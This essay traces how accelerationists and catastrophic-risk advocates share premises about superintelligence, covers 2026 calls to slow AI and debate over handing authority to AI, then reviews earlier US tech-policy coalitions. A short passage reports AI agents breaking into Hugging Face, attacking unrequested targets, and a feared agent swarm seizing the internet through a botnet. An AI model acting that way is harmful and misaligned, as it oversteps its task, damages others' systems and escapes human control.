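Many accelerationists and catastrophic-risk advocates hold largely the same beliefs about superintelligence. They believe that engineers can build it, that it may come soon, that AI may speed up its own development, and that the result would transform the world. They recommend opposite policies because they disagree about whether anyone could control it, what a delay would achieve and, in some cases, whether it would be a loss if AI replaced humanity. In the summer of 2026, these shared beliefs led employees and executives of rival labs to call for a way to slow AI development. By November, some of the same executives were arguing over how much authority to give AI systems.

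### Four shared premises

Effective accelerationism, the movement behind much of today's accelerationist camp, assumed from the start that machines could surpass people. In an early statement of its principles, the movement looked forward to a "technocapital singularity", the limit toward which it believed technology and markets were heading. Catastrophic-risk advocates describe a similar outcome. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the future will be weirder than that*, predicts either a slowdown in AI or a superintelligence that brings digital minds, self-replicating space probes and Dyson spheres (structures that capture most of a star's energy). The post favors the slowdown, but an accelerationist could accept the same predictions about superintelligence and want them to come true sooner.

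The linguist Emily Bender rejects the idea's basic premise. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It covers programs that predict protein shapes, recommend videos and match faces, and it began as a label that helped a group of researchers pitch unrelated projects to a funder. Progress in one of these programs is therefore little evidence of progress in the others. This warning is useful but applies less to claims about frontier models, because a single model can now write software, break into networks and work on open problems in mathematics.

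Both camps also think superintelligence may come soon. Sam Altman, whose company was racing to build it, wrote in June 2025 that humanity was close. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *AI #195* (November 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not. Much of the left declines to discuss the possibility. Kagan-Kans complained in *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026) that the left had convinced itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore. Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, is an exception.

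The expectation of rapid change depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) called for putting intelligence and energy into a feedback loop with no upper limit. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase that month.

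David Sacks did not share this expectation. In August 2025 he posted that no model was pulling far ahead of the others by improving itself, and that the doomers' story had been wrong. So only some accelerationists agree with catastrophic-risk advocates about self-improvement, and the agreement is probably strongest among people who build frontier models.

The camps sound most alike when they describe how much is at stake. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) interprets Andreessen's manifesto as a claim that AI development is a moral imperative. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and is unsure whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. He criticizes people who treat the risks in a quasi-religious way, but also thinks both accelerationists and safety advocates have failed to give the public something inspiring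 to fight for.

### Control, delay and successors

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World," Andreessen called AI a machine that people build, own and control, and dismissed the idea that it would develop its own goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face make this view harder to maintain. In Amodei's account, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. A program can do this kind of damage without having desires like a person's.

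An accelerationist can answer that the damage was small and that engineers learn from such failures. Amodei agrees that the damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a swarm that is more capable and no better behaved could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Whether delaying superintelligence helps depends partly on how much the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a year's delay would do 5, for example because cures arrive later. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, though nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Lowering it by one point would prevent an expected 10 units of harm, while lowering it by 0.1 point would prevent only 1. Two people can therefore agree completely about what AI will become and still support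 opposite policies, because one thinks a year of safety research would achieve more than the other does.

| What the person believes | Loss in a catastrophe | Net cut in its chance | Saving | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety work helps a lot | 1,000 | 1 point | 10 | Yes |
| A year of safety work helps a little | 1,000 | 0.1 point | 1 | No |
| It helps a lot, but a less careful rival catches up | 1,000 | 0.3 point | 3 | No |
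| It helps a lot, but an AI successor would preserve most of what matters | 200 | 1 point | 2 | No |

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he also argues that the odds of AI going badly depend on what developers do and are not fixed. A lab that spent the extra year preparing a bigger training run would do little to improve safety.

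The rival in the table's third row has long worried catastrophic-risk advocates. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether they would prefer that OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using hypothetical dates. He argued that campaigns to shame AI companies would mostly slow the ones that respond to shame. The same reasoning supports a delay that binds every lab.

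The bottom row concerns a disagreement about values. The early statement of effective accelerationism professed no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of intelligent life. Someone who holds that view may see digital minds that outlast humanity as its heirs, while most catastrophic-risk advocates would call the same outcome the catastrophe they fear. Many accelerationists would agree with them, and Andreessen's case for AI rests on what it can do for living people. This disagreement therefore doesn't neatly separate the camps.

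### A common ancestry

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think accelerationists and catastrophic-risk advocates resemble each other because they are factions of one tradition. In their view, the quarrel between the camps hides how much both want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. Their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle* takes its name from the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a hope of utopia through technology, and that they inherited ideas about improving the human stock from 20th-century eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists their article among several that contest the motives, values and scientific standing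 of claims about AGI.

The history partly supports their view. Astral Codex Ten points out that people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that then led the race. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. The blog compares the result to a world in which environmental activists and oil executives belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. Eliezer Yudkowsky went from trying to hasten superintelligence to trying to stop it, which is also consistent with their view.

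But the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades working on neural networks before he began warning about them, and people who have never heard of extropianism can examine the evidence about what the models can do. The origin matters more in the argument about successors, because no experiment can settle that question and a small circle's tastes may shape what its companies build. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a related complaint about technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

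Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything. This advice does not depend on the history. A pause advocate who would permit narrow medical AI but prohibit superintelligence wants something quite similar.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who opposed licensing in 2023, also object to what the two camps share, but they take AI's power more seriously than Bender does. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, criticizes both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI like a separate species. The essay uses "normal" to mean that people and organizations decide how quickly a technology changes their lives, and it applies the word even to technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

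To see why this might slow even very capable AI, suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The other 20 days go to clinical trials, building equipment or waiting for a committee. The project now takes 28 days, which is less than four times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would take 20 days. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will shrink those 20 days as well, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such obstacles to last.

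*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply on a personal blog, suggests that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't count against the essay's argument. A better objection is that bottlenecks restrain useful AI more than dangerous AI. A hospital can take years to adopt a diagnostic system, but dangerous AI can affect organizations that never adopted it, as OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face.

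The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* once explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. Yet in November 2025 the groups behind the two published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It recounts that some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

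The statement in *Asterisk* defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. The three *AI 2027* writers and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that nothing would be normal if someone built and deployed it within a decade. They disagree about whether that is likely. The *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it anytime soon.

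They also found policies that suit both futures: independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for companies that secretly let AI improve itself rapidly. Both groups would keep current AI from controlling critical systems, because nobody has solved how to align it with human intentions. These proposals are more specific than most joint statements in the AI debate, but they don't specify who would pay the auditors or what would happen to a model that failed.

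Both groups jointly forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. At least in mathematics, that forecast failed more than two years early. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in the field, though people still chose many of the problems. *AI 2027* had agreed to the forecast "only barely".

In a newer essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) partly accommodate this. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They plot how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives appear in the same corner as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The executives promise a century of progress in a few years, while the critics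 focus on slowing the technology. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and try to keep AI from disturbing them.

The three want more people to take both AI and its obstacles seriously. When someone points out that clinical trials will hold up new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster. Their description fits those pause advocates who see stopping AI development as the only hope. It is less fair to the many catastrophic-risk advocates who have campaigned for institutional reforms such as audits and incident reports.

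Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. Mathematics and much programming belong to the first group, since a proof, for example, is hard to find but comparatively easy to verify. When the researchers had frontier agents write AI research papers, an open-ended task, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. So by late 2026 it was clear that AI speeds up its own development, but not that it could run the whole process. The rejections reflect only the models tested, and the three researchers plan to repeat the test with better ones.

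### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which rests on the belief, shared by both camps, that AI could improve itself. It says AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and warns that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It had 1,134 signatures at release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

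The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. This let people with quite different fears sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination and wanted labs to start designing it without waiting for the government.

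The executives went further on September 12, when Amodei published his call to slow the improvement of models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz presents Musk's support as a shock, though Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter before launching his own AI company.

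Amodei's plan called for an agreement among companies in democracies, outside evaluators in the labs, and talks with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. The other two parts needed partners, and antitrust law was an obstacle to a private agreement, so by November he was asking Congress for legislation.

He also said democracies could slow down by no more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, a limit security hawks would recognize. If the lead were six months, a one-year delay would put Chinese labs six months ahead.

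Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". His challenge ignored the point of coordination, but he was right that the executives had endorsed slowing down without agreeing on a pace. The executives also had a political motive, because the midterms were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. The agreement was mainly among competitors who feared what they were building, and accelerationists outside the labs, such as Sacks, did not join it.

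### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

A slowdown does not settle what people should do with superintelligence once they have it. On November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argued that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and that if AI can prevent disasters better than any official, refusing to let it may likewise be unethical.

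That argument works better for cars than for governments. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anybody, so its safety record settles most of the question. People disagree about what a government should aim for, and a record of success cannot settle whose aims an AI should serve.

Executives at rival labs objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, had been making the same case for weeks. He said in an October lecture that the industry accepted a future run by machines because it seemed inevitable, not because people agreed it was good. The Harvard Crimson reported the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), and Ball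 published it in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the figure is best read as an impression.

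Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks giving AI the power to govern is "a terrible idea", but has mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He would consider limits on AI that builds more AI, and on deployments that destroy jobs too quickly. AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

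Amodei's distinction fits most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected, such as his wish to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. It fits less well with a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines AI systems distributing resources to humans according to what the systems think they should reward. Amodei presented this as one possible economy among others, and he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. But deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

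The objectors also had interests at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Some executives privately worried that talk of a handover would feed the public backlash. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, had just cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Conservative Christians had used much the same argument against the moratorium on state AI laws.

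Catastrophic-risk advocates are divided over handing decisions to AI. In a footnote to the common-ground statement, the *AI 2027* writers allow that it may someday make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea but finds the labs' alternatives either worse or too unstable to last. The only other plan he knows of that he considers less doomed is not building superintelligence.

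Governing and automating will be hard to keep separate in practice. Suppose a drug regulator asks an AI to assess every application, and its officials find they make worse decisions whenever they overrule the AI. After a few years, they approve whatever it recommends. An elected government still appoints the officials and could overrule the AI, so Altman and Amodei might both say people were in control. A court or legislature would have to decide how much an official must understand before their approval counts as a human decision.

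## Earlier cross-camp coalitions in technology regulation

Political opponents were working together on technology issues long before AI became an election issue. Enough time has passed to see what became of five American alliances, the earliest from 1993. The coalitions that defeated the Clipper chip and the copyright bills SOPA and PIPA broke up after they won. The 2006 campaign for net neutrality lost conservative members as the issue became partisan. The coalitions against media mergers and warrantless surveillance re-formed several times because the rules they opposed kept coming up for review or renewal.

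### The Clipper chip and encryption exports

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Investigators with a court order for a wiretap could collect both halves and decode the call. The Independent reported that officials presented this as a tempting offer, because most users had no encryption and the government restricted the alternatives.

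The opponents included computer companies, civil libertarians and cypherpunks (a loose group of programmers who wanted strong encryption for everyone). According to New America, a Washington think tank, leaders from across the political spectrum had joined them by 1994.

The ACLU and companies had different reasons for opposing government access to encrypted communications. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, compared encryption to the envelope, seal and signature on a letter and did not want the government's access built permanently into the network. Companies worried about sales, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the U.S. government could tap. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas took up the companies' argument in a speech in June 1994. A file on the speech in the archive of EFF, a digital rights group, includes the question of whether limits on a technology already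 available worldwide were simply hurting American industry.

The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a way to use the chip's encryption without the escrow. Each chip sent a block of data that let investigators find its key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum. That checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false blocks until one passed.

On July 20, 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration was dropping its demand for a single government-backed standard. In 2025, Cantwell, by then a senator, helped remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Meeks (1994), in *Jacking in from the "Where's Middle Ground?" Port*, credited the 1994 change to a nationwide grassroots campaign in which software companies were prominent.

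*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for the failure of key escrow: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, constitutional lawsuits, conflict with Congress, and industry's fears for its growth. It finds that the existing literature has done little to weigh them against one another. A 2003 account it cites holds that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have passed SAFE, a bill to free encryption from controls. But members of Congress introduced SAFE in 1996, almost two years after Gore's letter, so the bill can explain only the government's later concessions.

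The Clipper chip was no longer a serious proposal by mid-1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005), but American companies still could not generally sell strong encryption abroad. The version of Netscape's software approved for export used 40-bit keys. In August 1995, researchers in Europe showed that clusters of ordinary workstations could break one in eight days. The Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption products in January 2000.

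After that, the companies had what they wanted. Civil liberties groups went on to fight the Patriot Act of 2001, in which software companies had much less at stake. The companies and civil liberties groups allied again in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but that dispute reopened the question they had always agreed on.

### SOPA and PIPA

The next big victory for a cross-camp coalition came in 2012, with the defeat of SOPA in the House and PIPA in the Senate. The film and music industries backed these bills to stop foreign websites from distributing pirated work. The bills would have let courts order American companies to stop handling such a site's payments and advertising, and search engines to stop linking to it. Early versions would also have made internet providers block the site's address. The bills had cross-camp support too, from the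 U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the largest U.S. labor federation.

Google and other platforms opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act because they feared the cost of policing links and users' posts. Engineers warned that blocking web addresses would interfere with a new system for stopping hackers from redirecting traffic. Civil liberties groups and MoveOn, a left-wing campaign group, feared censorship, while Tea Party activists disliked giving the government more power over the internet. In Congress, the Democrats Ron Wyden and Zoe Lofgren worked with the Republican Darrell Issa against the bills.

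On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest SOPA and PIPA, and Google collected millions of signatures against the bills. Several senators who had sponsored PIPA withdrew their support. On January 20, Senate leaders postponed the vote on PIPA and SOPA's author shelved his bill, so neither reached a floor vote.

People who have studied the campaign disagree about who won it. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler and colleagues, who mapped the online debate from 2010, credited a network of small technology sites and activists, with Mike Masnick's Techdirt near its center. The film industry's chief lobbyist, Chris Dodd, accused large companies of abusing their power over what people read. The timing partly supports both views. Activists had built the opposition over more than a year, but most of the sponsors who withdrew did so only when some of the world's most popular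 websites joined in.

The winners soon disagreed about other internet bills. In April 2012 the House passed CISPA, which would have let companies share information about cyberattacks with the government. Facebook supported it, while the ACLU and EFF objected that it would expose users' private data. In 2017 a trade group that represented Google and Facebook endorsed a Senate bill to make websites liable for helping sex traffickers. EFF fought the bill because it expected sites to censor lawful speech. The Senate passed the final version in 2018 by 97 votes to 2, and only Wyden and the Republican Rand Paul voted against it.

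Fortune (2013) reported that many of the activists who helped defeat SOPA and PIPA were fighting government surveillance together a year later, but it called this an alliance of convenience, limited to privacy and online freedom.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not discriminate among the traffic they carry. In 2006, as Congress was rewriting telecommunications law, phone and cable companies wanted to be free to charge websites for faster delivery. The SavetheInternet.com Coalition formed that April to stop them. eWeek's *Coalition Sounds Off on Net Neutrality Legislation* (2006) lists MoveOn, the American Library Association and Gun Owners of America among its members. By the time the Senate Commerce Committee took up the bill, the coalition had more than 700 groups, along with Google, Microsoft and eBay, according to The Christian Science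 Monitor's *Congress weighs rules of Net access*.

The oddest pair in the net neutrality coalition were MoveOn and the Christian Coalition. Loeb's *Soul of a Citizen* recounts that Joan Blades of MoveOn and Roberta Combs of the Christian Coalition co-sponsored a retreat for leaders of left-wing and right-wing groups in December 2005. In June 2006, they wrote a joint article in The Washington Times urging senators to support a net neutrality bill by Olympia Snowe, a Republican, and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat (Combs and Blades, 2006).

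Both groups relied on the internet to reach their supporters and did not want a phone company to decide who could get through. Free Press' *One Million Americans Urge Senate to Save the Internet* quotes Michele Combs, also of the Christian Coalition, on keeping the internet a "free marketplace of ideas, products, and services". Gun Owners of America worried that providers might block sites that defended gun rights. Google and eBay also had a financial reason, because they were among the companies providers hoped to charge.

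Most organized conservatives already opposed net neutrality. On May 1, FreedomWorks (2006) led a letter that called the proposal government regulation of the internet and tied it to MoveOn's "extreme ideology". A week later, *Conservatives band against Net neutrality* (2006) reported that 24 groups had formed a rival Internet Freedom Coalition.

In June the House rejected a net neutrality amendment that the campaign supported, by 269 to 152, and the Snowe-Dorgan proposal failed in the Senate committee on an 11 to 11 tie. But the larger bill, by Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, never reached the Senate floor. When it died in December, MediaCitizen (2006) published the coalition's celebrations, including MoveOn's claim of a "huge victory for real people". The campaign had made a bill without net neutrality hard to pass, though Stevens had also run short of time, and his party lost control of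 Congress that November. The coalition had blocked a bill but had not won a law requiring net neutrality.

The Christian Coalition stayed in the coalition supporting net neutrality for a while. In March 2008, Michele Combs spoke for the group at a House hearing on the issue (Combs, 2008, *Written Statement of Michele Combs*). The same year, Christianity Today reported that 12 conservative groups had begun lobbying against net neutrality and that the issue was dividing Christian organizations. Barack Obama had promised net neutrality during his campaign, which tied it more closely to the Democratic Party.

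Gun Owners of America left the net neutrality coalition in August 2010, saying the issue had become government control of the internet. That December the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules, with its three Democrats in favor and its two Republicans opposed. In November 2011 the Senate voted along party lines, 52 to 46, to keep them. By 2014 Senator Ted Cruz was calling net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet".

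The policy had changed little. In 2006, conservatives could see it as protection from phone companies. Once a Democratic administration was writing and enforcing the rules, the conservatives who had joined the campaign had to decide whether they distrusted the companies or the government more. Most had been closer to the business side of their party from the start.

### Media ownership

Three years before the net neutrality campaign, several of its future members opposed the FCC over who could own television stations. On June 2, 2003, the commission voted 3 to 2 along party lines to let a company own stations that reached 45% of the national audience, up from 35%, and to let it own the top newspaper and a television station in the same city. Television Academy's *Senate Votes to Rescind FCC Regulations* reports that Michael Powell, the FCC's chairman, said the change was necessary to preserve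 broadcast television and respond to cable, satellite and the internet. The networks wanted more local stations to help them compete.

The Nation's *Congress Rebuffs the FCC* describes opposition to the FCC from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the National Organization for Women, Common Cause, media unions, musicians and minority journalists. They sent the agency more than two million messages. On the left, MoveOn gathered more than 340,000 signatures in a few weeks, and on the right, NRA members sent 300,000 postcards, according to Free Press' *Senators Lott and Dorgan hold news conference calling for rollback*.

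The NRA feared that a few large companies hostile to guns would shut its views out of the news. The ACLU told senators that consolidation reduced the number of voices and made it harder for minorities to enter the business. A local broadcaster had a more commercial reason to resist the networks' expansion. Capitol Broadcasting Company's *Senate Votes To Repeal New Media Rules* (2003), which reports the coalition's victory, acknowledges that the company was a member.

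On September 16, 2003, the Senate voted 55 to 40 for a resolution to overturn the FCC's new media ownership rules. Democracy Now!'s *Senate Votes 55-40 to Block FCC Media Rules* (2003) counts a dozen Republicans among the supporters, led by Trent Lott of Mississippi. It was only the second time the Senate had approved such a resolution, according to TV Technology's *Senate votes to wipe out FCC’s new media ownership rules*. But the House also had to agree, and President Bush had threatened a veto. PBS (2003) reported that in July House supporters had 163 of the 218 signatures they needed to force a vote. House leaders never held a vote on the resolution.

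A court did more than the resolution to block the new rules. Two weeks before the Senate voted, federal judges had suspended them at the request of Prometheus Radio Project, a small group that helps set up community stations. In 2004 the court sent most of the rules back to the FCC for revision. Meanwhile, under pressure from the coalition, Congress set a lower national limit than the FCC had, but at 39% it was just high enough for Viacom and News Corporation to keep all their stations.

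That June the Senate also voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that suspended the FCC's rules. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the vote followed "highly complex and unusual legislative procedures". The amendment also raised fines for indecent broadcasts, which hardly any senator wanted to oppose a few months after the singer Janet Jackson's exposure at the Super Bowl. Negotiators later dropped the amendment from the defense bill. As in the vote on the AI moratorium, not all 99 senators firmly supported the measure they voted for.

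The law requires the FCC to review its ownership rules every few years, and in late 2007 the commission again moved to relax the ban on owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city. Lott joined Dorgan in a bill to delay the change. The Senate passed another resolution of disapproval in May 2008, but the House again did not act. Republican and Democratic critics of media mergers were still working together after five years, but they could not get a measure past House leaders.

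### From the Amash amendment to the USA Freedom Act

The surveillance coalition has lasted longest. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of most Americans. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Two Michigan congressmen, Republican Justin Amash and Democrat John Conyers, proposed an amendment that would have limited collection under the relevant law to records connected with a person under investigation.

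*Unbowed, foes of NSA spying program vow to fight on* (Cassata, 2013) describes the leaders of the effort against the program as libertarian-leaning conservatives, Tea Party members and liberal Democrats who considered it unconstitutional. Unlike the NRA and the National Organization for Women in 2003, the two sides of this alliance gave much the same reason for their position. Roll Call's *Amash NSA Push Falls Just Short After Spirited Debate* (2013) lists their opponents as the Obama White House, the leaders of both parties, former attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

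The amendment lost by 205 votes to 217. The next day, the Federation of American Scientists' *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance* doubted that any intelligence program could continue for long with 49% of the House against it. Less than two years later, in June 2015, Congress voted to end the program by passing the USA Freedom Act, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. Bulk collection stopped that November after a transition period. The act left the records with the phone companies and required the government to ask a court for records linked to a specific person, account or device.

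It is hard to say how much of this the coalition achieved. The law behind the program was about to expire, which forced Congress to vote, and in May a federal appeals court had ruled that the law did not authorize bulk collection. The close vote of 2013 showed leaders that they probably couldn't renew the program unchanged, but without the deadline they might not have needed to renew it at all.

Passing a law also divided the reformers. Ted Poe, a Texas Republican, wanted the House Judiciary Committee to add limits on another program, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). House leaders had threatened to stop the bill if the committee did so. Just Security reports that Poe urged colleagues not to let those threats decide their votes, but "pragmatism won the day". Amash voted against the final act because he thought it was too weak.

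### Section 702 and the tied vote of 2024

Section 702 let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. If a target wrote to an American, the agencies got that message too, and the FBI could later search the collection for the American's name or email address without a warrant. Reformers want a judge to approve such searches. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, objects that the government has already lawfully collected the information. In testimony cited by Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), he warned against requiring a separate warrant in cases as serious as terrorism or espionage.

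Congress has set an expiration date every time it renewed the program, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains, so the argument returns every few years. Between renewals, the reformers can attach amendments to spending bills. One by Lofgren and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, passed the House in June 2014. IVN's *House Passes Bipartisan Amendment to Curb NSA Surveillance* quotes Massie's view that a quick vote had left opponents no time for a "disinformation campaign". Negotiators removed the amendment from the final bill, and a similar one lost in June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

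Three narrow or notable defeats show how the opposition to limits changed.

| House vote | Result | Republicans against | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: end bulk collection of phone records | 205 to 217 | 134 | 83 |
| 2019: restrict Section 702 | 175 to 253 | 127 | 126 |
| 2024: require a warrant to search for Americans | 212 to 212 | 86 | 126 |

The proposals differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Distrust of the president in office explains some of the Republican change. Trump and his supporters believed that the FBI had spied on his 2016 campaign, and in April 2024 he posted "Kill FISA", though WSVN notes that investigators had not used Section 702 against the campaign. But distrust of the president does not explain the Democratic votes well, because as many Democrats opposed limits in 2019, under Trump, as in 2024, under Biden.

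One more vote would have added the warrant requirement to the House bill in 2024. Members of the alliance blamed lawmakers in both parties. Andy Biggs, the Arizona Republican who sponsored the amendment, attacked the 86 Republicans who had "voted with Joe Biden and the Uniparty", The Daily Signal reported. *Lieu, Neguse, Other Dems Tank Tie Vote on Key Privacy Protection* (2024), from the progressive group Demand Progress, blamed Democrats such as Ted Lieu.

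The House then renewed Section 702 by 273 votes to 147. Axios' *House passes modified spy bill after days of uncertainty* (2024) reports that Republicans had cut the renewal from five years to two, which would give them another chance to change the law if Trump won.

### The 2026 renewal fight

Trump did win, but by 2026 he wanted Section 702 renewed. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the military "desperately needs" it. Some Republicans still resisted, and in April they defeated renewals of five years and 18 months. The House then passed a three-year version with criminal penalties for misuse but no warrant requirement. The vote was 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans opposed. In the House Rules Committee's *Vote No. 280*, a motion to let the full House vote on Biggs's warrant amendment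 had failed on another tie, 6 to 6, with the Republicans Ralph Norman and Chip Roy joining four Democrats in support.

Democratic objections concerned Trump as much as the law. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, complained that the bill relied on FBI Director Kash Patel "to be the check and balance against Kash Patel", according to NOTUS's *House Votes to Extend Surveillance Program After Intense Wrangling* (2026). The Senate refused to take up the House bill, which also banned a government digital currency, and Congress extended the old law for 45 days instead.

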